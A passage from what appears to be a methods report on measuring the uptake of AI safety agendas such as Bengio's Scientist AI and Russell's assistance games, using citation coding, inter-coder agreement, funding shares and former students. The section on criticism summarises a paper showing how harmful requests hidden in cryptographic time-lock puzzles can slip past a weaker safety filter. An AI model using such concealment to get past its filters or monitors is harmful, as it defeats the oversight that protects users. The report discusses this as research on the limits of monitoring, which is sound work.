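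Respondents might have exaggerated the influence of famous papers because that seemed the respectable answer. If so, a reminder of the citation count should have made them exaggerate more, but the supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* reports no detectable effect of the reminder on stated influence. The survey has other weaknesses, because people were recalling choices about three years old and most of those contacted did not reply. The 15 fields also did not include computer science, although electrical engineering and telecommunications come fairly close.

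### A finding that reversed

The same team had earlier reported quite different results in *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2018), a conference report marked as preliminary. They found that each citation of a famous paper reflected as much influence as a citation of an obscure one, that citing authors knew the famous papers less well, and that status signals entirely explained why highly cited papers seemed better.

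All three findings had changed by 2022. Respondents now knew highly cited papers better and rated them somewhat more highly even when the survey did not display citation counts. The finding on influence had already reversed in *Citations Systematically Misrepresent the Quality and Impact of Research Articles* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020). References with one citation had about a 10 per cent chance of major influence, and the chance was roughly three times as high for those with more than about 3,000.

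Teplitskiy and colleagues don't appear to have explained the change. The comparison of references within one person's list doesn't seem to account for it, because the 2020 version also found the pattern in a simpler analysis that controlled for field and year. The data may have changed, since the 2022 paper mentions an earlier pilot study in other disciplines that the 2020 version may have drawn on. The later result deserves more weight because it comes with full methods and a large sample, but the reversal is a reason not to apply its exact ratios to another field.

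### Citations of a famous author

Even by the more generous 2020 estimate, nearly two-thirds of citations to very famous papers did not reflect major influence. A seed paper could therefore have thousands of citations from work it did not influence in any major way. Some researchers cite a well-known expert to lend authority to their own argument, and an eminent entrant's paper suits that purpose well.

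But fame can also lead to closer reading. Respondents found highly cited papers earlier in their projects, and more often through a colleague or a talk. A researcher who hears of assistance games before designing an experiment can build the experiment around them, while one who learns of them when writing up can add only a sentence. This is a correlation, and better papers may attract both citations and careful readers.

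The survey concerns famous papers, whereas a famous author's newest paper starts with no citations. Respondents could see authors' names whether or not they saw the counts, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a name. Experiments on reviewers test that effect more directly. When an eminent scientist who is new to a field has a large citation count, it is unclear in advance whether the count contains more passing mentions than usual or fewer, so somebody has to read the citing papers to find out.

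### A coding scheme

The scheme below sorts citing papers into five groups and matches each to the ladder of influence.

| Code | Decision rule | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | The paper names the agenda, or describes it in a sentence or two, and moves on. | Noticed |
| Background | The paper explains how the agenda works, but its own argument would stand if an editor cut the explanation. | Noticed |
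| Argument against | The paper gives reasons for a claim about the agenda that its proponents could dispute. | Engaged with |
| Method used | The main finding depends on a definition, model or procedure that the paper takes from the agenda unchanged. | Used |
| Result extended | The main finding generalises, strengthens or alters something that the agenda supplied. | Used |

The coder reads a paper's abstract, its conclusion and every passage that cites a seed paper, then gives the paper the highest code whose rule it clearly meets. As on the ladder, doubtful cases take the lower code. A favourable test or comparison also goes in the third group, with a note saying so. Removing authors' names from the coders' copies helps, since a coder who knows that a paper comes from Bengio's own organisation may find deep engagement because they expect it.

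The scheme has a built-in bias because, as Teplitskiy and colleagues point out, an outside reader can recognise only the influence that shows in the text. If a paper on assistance games inspired someone's whole project but gets one line in the introduction, the coder will record a passing mention. A researcher could check the coding by sending the survey's five-point question to all 75 papers' authors, but at a 15 per cent response rate only about eleven would answer.

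### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the same papers independently, because a rule that only its inventor can apply is of little use. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of papers to which they give the same code. This can be high by chance, especially if most papers belong to one group. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned codes at random but at the same rates as before. Multiplying the two coders' rates for each code and adding up the products gives pₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

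Suppose two coders read 40 of the invented agenda's 75 papers and decide only whether each citation is substantive, meaning the paper falls into one of the last three groups.

| | B: substantive | B: not substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **A: substantive** | 10 | 4 |
| **A: not substantive** | 2 | 24 |

The two coders agree on 34 of the 40 papers, so pₒ = 34/40 = 0.85. Coder A finds a substantive citation in 14 papers (35 per cent) and coder B in 12 (30 per cent), which gives pₑ = 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. By a common convention that is "substantial" agreement, but the coders disagree on six papers.

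Suppose instead that they agree that one paper is substantive and 37 are not, and each calls one further paper substantive that the other does not. They agree on 95 per cent of the papers, but kappa falls to 0.47, because two people who almost always answer "no" will usually agree by chance. An agenda with few serious users is likely to produce this pattern, so a study should publish the whole table as well as kappa. With all five codes, a weighted kappa can treat confusion between neighbouring groups as a smaller error than confusion between a passing mention and an extension.

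### The scheme applied to real papers

The citation of Scientist AI in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents that do scientific work, is clearly a passing mention. It is one sentence in a paragraph on why such agents should stay under human supervision.

The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* discusses the agenda at much greater length, with a full section on Scientist AI. It proposes an assurance design in which several independent checks surround an AI agent. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. Bengio's Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and other software compares those estimates with fixed limits. However, the design calls for one or more supervisory models "such as" the Predictor. Another model could fill the role, so the correct code for this citation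 is background.

It is also an affiliated paper, because Bengio wrote it with Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Under the co-authorship rule, Lu now counts as affiliated too, as will Lu's future papers on Scientist AI.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is harder to code. It compares ways of making AI safe to see whether they would fail independently or together, and Scientist AI is its only example of safety by design. A coder who read only the section introducing the proposal would code the citation as background. But Bengio could dispute whether Scientist AI shares its weaknesses with other methods, so the comparison belongs in the third group.

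Two other papers build on Scientist AI but do not clearly belong in the fourth or fifth group. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that follows established engineering practice and produces safety proofs that ordinary software can check. This adapts Bengio's idea, but the case for checking proofs with ordinary software does not depend on it. The claim that Scientist AI's feasibility implies Engineer AI's is disputable, so this citation is also cautiously placed in the third group and marked favourable.

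The other is *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who did not co-write either Scientist AI seed paper. Heitzig starts from the fact that a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a founder asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If announcing either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would make that forecast correct, an AI that chooses between them is influencing the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the AI instead report a set of probabilities, picked by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves it no choice.

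Bengio and colleagues want any such choice to follow criteria that people write down in advance and can audit, and Heitzig offers his rule as one such criterion. That section on its own would count as an extension. But his method works without Scientist AI, so the paper as a whole stays in the third group.

Assistance games provide clearer examples of the last two codes. The 2026 paper on provably optimal learning algorithms takes Russell's game as given, so it counts as "method used". The affiliated 2020 paper on multi-principal assistance games changes the game, so it counts as "result extended". These few papers were not a random sample, so we can't infer either agenda's success rate from them. But they illustrate how much easier it is to use a precise mathematical definition than a broad design.

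### Classifiers and language models

It is feasible to read 75 papers but probably not several thousand. Automated citation classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. A typical one takes the text around a citation, perhaps with the section title, and predicts the citation's purpose from wording such as "we use" or "in contrast to". This works best when authors state their purpose near the reference. A classifier given only the descriptive passage would probably miscode *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

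A language model can instead be given the decision rules and the whole paper, choose a code and quote the sentences that support its choice. A person can then check the quotations quickly. Like the human coders, the model should work from copies without authors' names. Its kappa with each human coder should be compared with the kappa between the two humans.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for either kind of system on citations of these agendas. A figure from another field would be a poor substitute, because the effect of errors depends on how common substantive citations are. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of substantive citations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 5 per cent of an agenda's citations are substantive, the classifier will flag 13.5 per cent. If 30 per cent are, it will flag 31 per cent. A sixfold difference between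 two agendas would therefore look little more than twofold, which favours the agenda more often cited in passing.

A random sample coded by hand makes it possible to correct for this. If m is the share that the classifier flags, s the share of substantive citations it catches and f the share of other citations it wrongly flags, then

true share = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the first agenda this gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5 per cent, which is the correct figure. The researcher needs to estimate s and f separately for each agenda, since a classifier may recognise the use of a mathematical game more easily than the use of a design like Scientist AI. The sample also needs enough substantive citations to estimate s, which is difficult when they are rare.

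### Whether criticism counts

Criticism can count as the strongest kind of influence on the survey's scale, because someone who spends a year refuting a paper would have to answer that it motivated the entire project. But an agenda that inspired 50 refutations and no other work would hardly be a success.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Sarah Ball and five co-authors, shows why each critical paper needs a closer look. Its main theorem relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can put a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A powerful AI has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. Another theorem shows that even a filter with more computing power than the AI can fail to recognise harmful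 answers.

Ball and her co-authors apply the second theorem to Bengio's suggestion that one Scientist AI could propose experiments and a stronger one could check them for danger. They anticipate the reply that a Scientist AI would be more trustworthy than the AI in their proof, and answer that it is then unclear why a second one is needed. This is a difficulty for the proposal, but not a decisive one. The theorems establish that some AI systems defeat filters, and Ball and her co-authors concede that the systems they construct are contrived. A second system could also catch mistakes made by a first one that is not trying to deceive anyone.

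The theorems do not depend on Scientist AI, which matters more for measurement. Ball and her co-authors use it to illustrate their message, and none of the six wrote either seed paper. They could have proved the same results without Bengio's agenda and chosen another illustration. Their paper engages with the agenda seriously, but there is little sign that the agenda changed their research. Bengio's fame may have made his proposal a more attractive illustration, in which case some of the criticism an eminent entrant receives is also due to fame.

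Criticism can influence the agenda in turn. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs, such as for creative thought, into auditable code that the Predictor controls. The agent no longer has to be a separate, opaque system, which partly answers the question of why anyone would pair a trustworthy AI with an untrusted one. The change came about a year after the criticism, but the timing alone does not show that the criticism prompted it. An acknowledgement or a dated record of the design discussions would be better evidence.

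Critical papers should therefore have their own line in the results. If 48 of the invented agenda's 75 independent papers only mention or describe it, 15 argue about it and 12 use or extend it, then 36 per cent of the citations are substantive but only 16 per cent are evidence of adoption. Counting the 15 critical papers as adoption would more than double the apparent adoption, and leaving them out would hide that other researchers thought the agenda worth arguing about.

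## Funding shares

Funders often back an agenda before anyone outside it has written a paper that uses it, so grants can reveal support years earlier than citations do. To compare agendas, divide the money for work on one agenda in a given year, A, by all the money for safety research in that year, T:

funding share = A / T

Everything counted in A must also be counted in T. This is easy to get wrong because the most recent broad list of safety funders covers only philanthropy. If T comes from that list and A includes a government grant, dividing A by T does not give a funding share.

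### What goes into the sum

Funders can cancel money they have promised. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled an £18 million competition for machine-learning work on provable safety before choosing a winner. The £18 million would count towards that year's commitments but not its spending. Spending is the better guide to how much research took place, but organisations tend to publish it late or not at all. Commitments are easier to find and show what a funder believed at the time. Either measure is suitable if it is used for both A and T.

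Most large commitments also cover several years. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which he will pay over three to seven years, according to *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). That works out to an average of between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Without a payment schedule, the usual approach is to divide the sum evenly over the stated period and give a range if the period is uncertain.

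T should include public programmes only to the extent that they pay for safety research. Dobler (2026) reports in *Großbritannien gibt 720 Millionen Euro gegen KI-Risiken aus, am meisten für Biosicherheit* that Britain is spending about €720 million to counter AI risks, most of it on biosecurity. Biosecurity laboratories may well limit the damage from misused AI, but researchers working on assistance games or Scientist AI were never competing for that money.

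Spending inside AI companies is the hardest to count. An OpenAI engineer built the prototype of Aaronson's watermark, so a total that excluded company money would show almost no funding for that agenda. But the leading companies don't appear to publish comparable annual figures for safety research, and much of their work to make products safe is also ordinary product work. It seems best to leave company spending out of the main figure, label that figure as funding outside the companies, and show separately how much a plausible guess at company spending would change it.

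### LawZero

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Be Giant puts the launch funding at $40 million, which is probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. By August, a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, of undisclosed size, had helped bring the total to more than US$35 million. That total includes the launch money, so adding the two figures would overstate LawZero's funding by US$30 million.

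The government money also appeared in the news several times before the governments committed it. On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a potential area of cooperation. Five days later *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported a letter of intent in which Canada's government promised to be a "meaningful backer". LawZero (2026) announced the sum on 16 September, "a commitment of up to" C$300 million from the two countries.

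Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with up to C$300 million, though the headline of Riehl (2026), *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, omits "up to". An AFP report carried in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, puts Germany's half at €100 million, for research and development at a new German site. Riehl adds that LawZero will enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The number of years is missing from both accounts, so any annual figure depends on an assumed period.

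### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has a longer funding record, with most of the money coming from one funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). A supplement of $200,000 over two years followed in November 2019 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, 2019). The January 2021 renewal was for $11,955,246 over five years, but Open Philanthropy updated that amount in April 2024, so the original figure may have been different. The main grant's annual rate rose from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million.

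Some of the centre's support went through other organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit, received $705,000 over two years to continue its work with CHAI and another $500,000 over two years to support CHAI's interns. A search of grant databases for Russell's name or the university's could miss both grants but might find $17,000 given to a publicity firm to promote *Human Compatible*. That money bought attention, so it should be excluded from A.

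These totals are an upper limit on what the grants gave the agenda, because they are for a whole centre and assistance games are only part of what it studies. The 2016 write-up lists topics the centre might pursue, such as learning human values from text and video, but the list does not name assistance games. A simple method could give a closer estimate. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts 89 organisations supported by one funder into one or two causes each, based on their websites, and adds up the money for each cause. The same method could work for CHAI's projects if someone could find out what each one cost.

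### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

The largest public programme on provable safety is ARIA's Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, averaging about £17 million a year. Its original director was David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and its plan followed that paper closely. Researchers would build tools for writing world models and specifications, a machine-learning team would train AI to use them, and other teams would test the resulting "gatekeeper" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

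The £18 million was for the machine-learning team. ARIA had invited up to five groups to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he probably would not have picked any of them, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague suggested stopping immediately.

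In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million moved to the tools. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The tools were fully funded by then, but ARIA had yet to allocate some of the money for applications. ARIA is now seeking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a second team will then attack that software, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

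The programme's headline budget stayed at £59 million when its research changed, so a funding share based on that figure would miss the change. The programme now funds verified software, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro asked for in 2023. The gatekeeper around a powerful AI, the more distinctive idea in the 2024 paper, no longer has a dedicated team. A careful count would still credit the agenda with the tools, since they cover world models and specifications, but would list the cybersecurity projects separately. One reason for the change was faster progress in AI, which is no objection to the agenda. Another was doubt that governments will agree on gatekeepers, which makes it less certain that anyone will adopt the agenda.

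### Total safety funding

The best recent denominator for funding shares comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that estimates giving by eleven philanthropic funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

LawZero's US$35 million would be about 6 per cent of the 2025 total, after adding it to T in case the list omits LawZero's donors. But the $400 million for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it has made public, and it gave around $1 billion to all causes that year. Even if the whole difference had gone to AI safety, which it did not, LawZero's share would still be 3 per cent. For comparison, the annual portion of CHAI's 2021 grant is 0.4 per cent of the 2025 total, though CHAI had other income.

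The figures for 2026 are less reliable. The bulletin's estimate for Longview Philanthropy doubles the figure for the first half of the year, and its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is for a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. Some money may be counted twice, when one funder on the list gives to another. The total also includes money for policy work and training, which the bulletin doesn't separate from research.

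The table shows the Canadian and German commitment as a share of several funding totals, taking C$300 million as US$215 million. It assumes that the governments pay in full and spread the money evenly over five years. The commitment is added to each total before the share is calculated.

| Other safety money in 2026 | Amount | Share if all counted in 2026 | Share if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
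| Philanthropy, supposing half is for research | $0.9bn | 19% | 4.6% |
| All philanthropy in the bulletin | $1.8bn | 11% | 2.3% |
| The same plus all British spending on AI risks | $2.6bn | 8% | 1.6% |
| The same plus an invented $2bn for laboratories | $4.6bn | 4% | 0.9% |

Changing either the denominator or the period changes the share by a factor of four to five. The third row's denominator is too large because it includes all the biosecurity money and treats it as one year's spending. With the bulletin's philanthropy as the denominator and a period of three to five years, the commitment is roughly 2 to 4 per cent of safety funding outside the laboratories. That is a large share for one organisation, but a newspaper reader who saw only "$300 million" might have guessed a much larger one.

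An agenda's share of safety funding may soon fall simply because total funding grows. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much new wealth could reach the field, starting from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If safety funding reached $10 billion a year, LawZero's US$43 million would be 0.4 per cent of the total, even if interest in Scientist AI had not declined. Studies that track shares over time should therefore report the amounts as well.

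### Who receives the money

All the money described so far for LawZero and CHAI is affiliated, since it went to organisations that Bengio and Russell founded or led, or to a partner for work with them. It shows that funders trust the two scientists, but it is much weaker evidence that they prefer these agendas to others, because many funders might have paid for whatever Bengio or Russell chose to do next.

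A grant to an independent group depends on more people than a grant to the scientist's own organization. Researchers with other options have to decide that the agenda is worth several years of work, and a funder has to choose their proposal over others. A grant for a team in Seoul to bound R_shell, the term in Bengio's safety argument that nobody can yet compute, would therefore be stronger evidence of adoption than another million dollars for his organization, LawZero. No public list of such grants for Scientist AI appears to exist.

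A count should also record who chose the recipient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was co-written by Dalrymple and Ammann, so affiliated people have directed ARIA's programme throughout, even though universities, companies and non-profits can all apply. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund that Canada joined in 2025, is open to a wider range of ideas and offers researchers up to C$1.8 million in grants (Government of Canada, 2025). But Bengio sits on its advisory board, so any grant it made for work on Scientist AI would not be wholly independent either.

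Even independent funding can make an agenda look more widely adopted than it is. Researchers who have verified software for twenty years can apply to ARIA by describing their existing work in the programme's vocabulary, then continue it unchanged. Comparing their papers from before and after the grant would show whether it changed their work. The end of the programme in 2027 will provide another test, because researchers who joined only for the money will probably drop the agenda.

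Money for the scientist's own organisation still matters as a cause of later research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not plan to announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide that soon. If that was right, the grant made possible much of the later work by CHAI's students and staff, some of which has since been useful to independent researchers. Prizes seem able to move researchers to a topic without extra funding, but an agenda that needs its own data centre can hardly proceed without it.

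Funding takes time to affect research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events in 18 research directions, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. It therefore makes more sense to compare LawZero's 2026 funding with independent papers from 2028 or 2029 than with those from 2026. If no such papers appear, the funding will have sustained work on the agenda without spreading it to other researchers.

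### Reading a funder's reasons

Grant write-ups often explain why a funder chose one recipient over another. A coder can classify each stated reason as about the person, the idea, the national interest or something else, then judge whether the reasons would still justify the grant if an unknown scientist had made the same proposal.

Much of the support described in Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up would not count as support for Russell's agenda. Open Philanthropy praised Russell as a good communicator with a good reputation, and as more focused on the risks that concerned it than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Its other main reason was that academic centres help to establish new fields, which would also apply to a centre with a different agenda. It forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a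 reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers. The centre could meet both conditions without anyone using assistance games.

In an early version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA argued that existing safety techniques had serious limitations and that very little research had gone into quantitative guarantees. This argument was about the idea and did not depend on any named person. Calls for proposals are especially useful here because a funder writes them before it knows who will win. ARIA's cancelled call, *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), contained technical and organisational questions for applicants and listed the criteria for judging the answers.

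The reasons behind the LawZero commitment are mixed. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), which announced the February declaration, introduces LawZero by citing its founder's Turing Award and includes aims such as reducing dependence on foreign technology. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "sovereign AI capacity" and of building AI "on Canadian terms". His German colleague Karsten Wildberger gave a reason closer to the agenda, calling the project an alternative to potentially uncontrollable autonomous agents. A famous Canadian proposing a different AI design might have served the aims in the announcement and in Solomon's remarks equally well.

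The reasons funders publish for their grants also serve as publicity. Berkeley's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's write-up before it appeared, and ministers speaking at a technology conference have an audience to please. When LawZero announced a grant, it pointed to Bengio's citation record, but a recipient's account of its own appeal is not evidence of what persuaded the donor. Reviewers' scores and the minutes of funding meetings would be far better evidence, but funders seldom release them.

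## Students, hires and headcount

People hired with grant money may continue working on an agenda after the money runs out or drop it as soon as they leave. A study of people therefore needs to count how many work on the agenda now, how many the scientist has trained, and how many of those trainees still work on it after moving elsewhere. The third count is needed because a professor can train dozens of researchers who never work on the agenda again.

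### Working on the agenda now

Surveys of the field usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their working time on an agenda count as one. The most useful recent figures come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which the firm Arb Research produced with funding from Coefficient Giving. The last column below shows these figures divided by 600, a September 2025 estimate of the FTE in all technical safety research.

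| Agenda | Papers | FTE | Share of 600 FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 | 0.2–1.7% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | 10–100 | 1.7–17% |
| Assistance games | 5 | no estimate | unknown |
| Brain-like AI safety | 6 | 1–5 | 0.2–0.8% |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 | 17–33% |

Reverse engineering means working out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Steve Byrnes's programme, brain-like AI safety, is the nearest match to Hinton's suggestion. Neither that suggestion nor Aaronson's watermark has its own entry.

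These ranges are too wide for most comparisons. Guaranteed-safe AI might have the same number of FTE as Scientist AI or a hundred times as many. Output per person is no clearer, since Scientist AI produced between 0.2 and 2 papers per FTE and reverse engineering between 0.17 and 0.33. About the only safe conclusion is that reverse engineering has at least ten times as many FTE as Scientist AI. The ranges would also hide growth. An agenda that started with one FTE and grew by 20 per cent a year, roughly the field's rate, would take more than twelve years to outgrow the 1–10 range.

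The paper counts have a firmer basis. According to the review's *Methodology*, its team collected more than 3,000 links from preprints, forum posts, newsletters and the publications of about 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered and sorted the links, and people then checked and reclassified what remained. The finished review has about 800 links, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and uses only public information. The team spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. It warns that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that their work is unimportant. It does not explain how it arrived at the FTE ranges.

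Two of the team's choices matter especially for eminent entrants. A person or paper can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would count some people twice. The 2025 edition also groups work more by type of solution and less by what the team calls charisma. That makes it a better guide to ideas than to leaders, but harder to compare with earlier years.

The estimate of 600 FTE also has problems. Its author listed 70 technical organisations, estimated the staff of each and added them up, then did the same for policy and advocacy groups, which came to about 500 FTE. The 2022 figures were 300 and 100. But the list includes Apart Research twice, at 10 and 40 FTE, and omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. It also allots a total of only 85 FTE to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *Shallow review* puts more than 500 FTE "in some sense" on iterative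 alignment alone, the routine work of adjusting models to behave better. If that work counts as safety research, 600 is far too low and every share in the table should be smaller.

Even a single organisation's staff is hard to count. The same list shows 10 FTE at LawZero in September 2025, although LawZero announced a technical team of "over 15" researchers that June. The list shows 5 FTE in Tegmark's group at MIT, all under interpretability, so it would probably be wrong to count them as working on provable safety.

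The review names six people under assistance games: Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Joar Skalse, Caspar Oesterheld and David Krueger. Russell, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan wrote the 2016 paper, and Skalse wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Russell and others. Krueger holds an affiliate's title at Russell's centre, CHAI, and the rule counts doubtful cases like his as affiliated. At most one of the six, Oesterheld, is therefore independent. However, the review lists them only as "some names", and such a list would naturally start with the best-known people.

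### An author on both sides

Tomáš Gavenčiak, who co-wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, is also third author of the fullest statement of Bengio's agenda, the July 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues. Of that paper's sixteen authors, ten list LawZero as an affiliation and four list Arb Research, the firm that produced the headcount for the agenda.

This isn't evidence that anyone inflated the estimate. The review came first, and an entry of two papers and 1–10 FTE is not flattering. Someone in contact with LawZero might also have known its headcount better than an outsider. But the collaboration could have begun while the team was preparing the review, and an author list doesn't show when people started working together.

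Under the affiliation rule, Gavenčiak is affiliated with Scientist AI from the 2026 paper onwards, so a new edition with his name on it would be an affiliated source for that agenda, though not for assistance games. Somebody outside both organisations could easily fix this by recounting the one affected entry from staff pages and author lists.

No 2026 edition appears to be out as of early December. The team has said it is considering replacing the annual review with a continuously updated one. That would help measure growth only if the team kept dated copies and narrowed the ranges.

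### Trained by the scientist

While students work under an eminent scientist, it is hard to tell whether they chose the agenda or the supervisor. The supervisor suggests topics, often pays for the work and later writes the references. After they leave, the old topic has to compete with a new employer's priorities and with whatever else has become interesting. Former students who stick with it probably do so because they find it useful. The retention rate measures how many do:

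retention rate = K / L

L is the number of people who used the agenda while training with the scientist and left at least two years ago. K is how many of them have used it in the past two years in work the scientist did not co-write. "Used" means the same as on the ladder of influence. The two-year wait excludes most papers people began before they left.

Suppose a scientist has trained 40 people, of whom 24 left at least two years ago. Sixteen of those 24 used the agenda during their training, and 4 still do. The retention rate is 4/16, or 25 per cent. Dividing by 40 would give 10 per cent, but would count current students and people who never worked on the agenda as having abandoned it.

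A scientist with many trainees and a low retention rate has been influential more as a teacher than as the author of an agenda. Rohin Shah's career illustrates the difference. According to CHAI's *Our People*, he joined the centre in the fourth year of his doctorate, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He then worked on systems that learn to assist a person without initially knowing what the person wants, which is close to the central idea of Russell's agenda. He is now on Google DeepMind's safety team, and the *Shallow review* lists him under debate between AIs and iterative alignment but not under assistance games. Russell's centre helped to train a safety researcher who may no longer use its best-known idea.

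Many of Shah's colleagues also stayed close to the field. CHAI lists 22 alumni, including administrators and engineers. Seven are at universities, seven at Google, OpenAI or Meta, five at non-profits that work on AI safety, and two at smaller companies. One has no listed employer. That is an impressive record for a training centre, but it doesn't show whether the alumni kept using assistance games after they left.

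### Nine people whom Russell trained

The table below uses a narrower rule. It lists everyone in the alumni or affiliates section of CHAI's page who is described there as a student or postdoctoral researcher Russell advised, supervised or mentored. It excludes interns, and the employers are those given on CHAI's page.

| Person | Role at Berkeley | Listed employer | Recent papers use assistance games? |
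|---|---|---|---|
| Erdem Biyik | Postdoc | University of Southern California | Not established |
| Lawrence Chan | PhD student | METR | Not established |
| Scott Emmons | PhD student | Google DeepMind | Yes, with Russell |
| Daniel Filan | PhD student | MATS | Not established |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD student | MIT | Probably |
| Thanard Kurutach | PhD student | Cruise | Not established |
| George Matheos | Undergraduate | MIT (PhD student) | Not established |
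| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc | Oregon State University | Not established |
| Sam Toyer | PhD student | OpenAI | Not established |

METR evaluates AI models, and MATS trains safety researchers. "Not established" means that the *Shallow review* does not name the person among the six people it lists for assistance games. The answer could still be yes, but someone would have to read the person's papers from the past two years to find out. Hadfield-Menell is marked "probably" because he is one of the six.

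The evidence for Emmons is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), which extends one of the agenda's seed papers and is listed in *Stuart Russell 0001*, dblp's bibliography of Russell's work. Emmons is its last author, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Its first author, Andrew Garber, was a CHAI intern who came to work with Emmons on games in which the AI observes more than the human does. So Emmons, a student of Russell's, was passing the agenda on to someone younger. But Russell is also an author, so the paper doesn't count towards K.

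A strict count gives no confirmed cases of retention among the nine, and a lenient one gives two. Neither is enough to calculate a retention rate, because seven of the answers are missing and CHAI's page seldom makes clear who used assistance games while at Berkeley. The page is also out of date in places. It still lists Hanlin Zhu as a current student, whereas BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research laboratory, lists his next job as a post at OpenAI. Zhu studied how language models reason, under Russell and a second adviser. He counts as a person trained, but on that description he would not belong in L.

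The selection rule also leaves out Shah, whose entry lists no adviser, and Jaime Fisac, now at Princeton, who worked at CHAI on solving the 2016 game with realistic models of human teaching. According to his entry, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths guided him. A full study would start from CHAI's papers on assistance games and follow each author forward, whoever supervised them.

Retention has limits as a measure even with complete data. People who move to companies may use an idea in work they can't publish, so a low rate could partly reflect secrecy. Everyone in K is still affiliated, so even a high rate would not show that the agenda has persuaded outsiders. The rate also needs a comparison, because most researchers change topics after a doctorate. The obvious comparison group is students who left similar departments in the same years but had less famous supervisors.

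### Bridges between institutions

A professor can end up at the centre of a network of collaborations when former students move to different employers and keep writing papers together. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95 per cent of these authors are connected through shared papers in a single network.

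The study ranks authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

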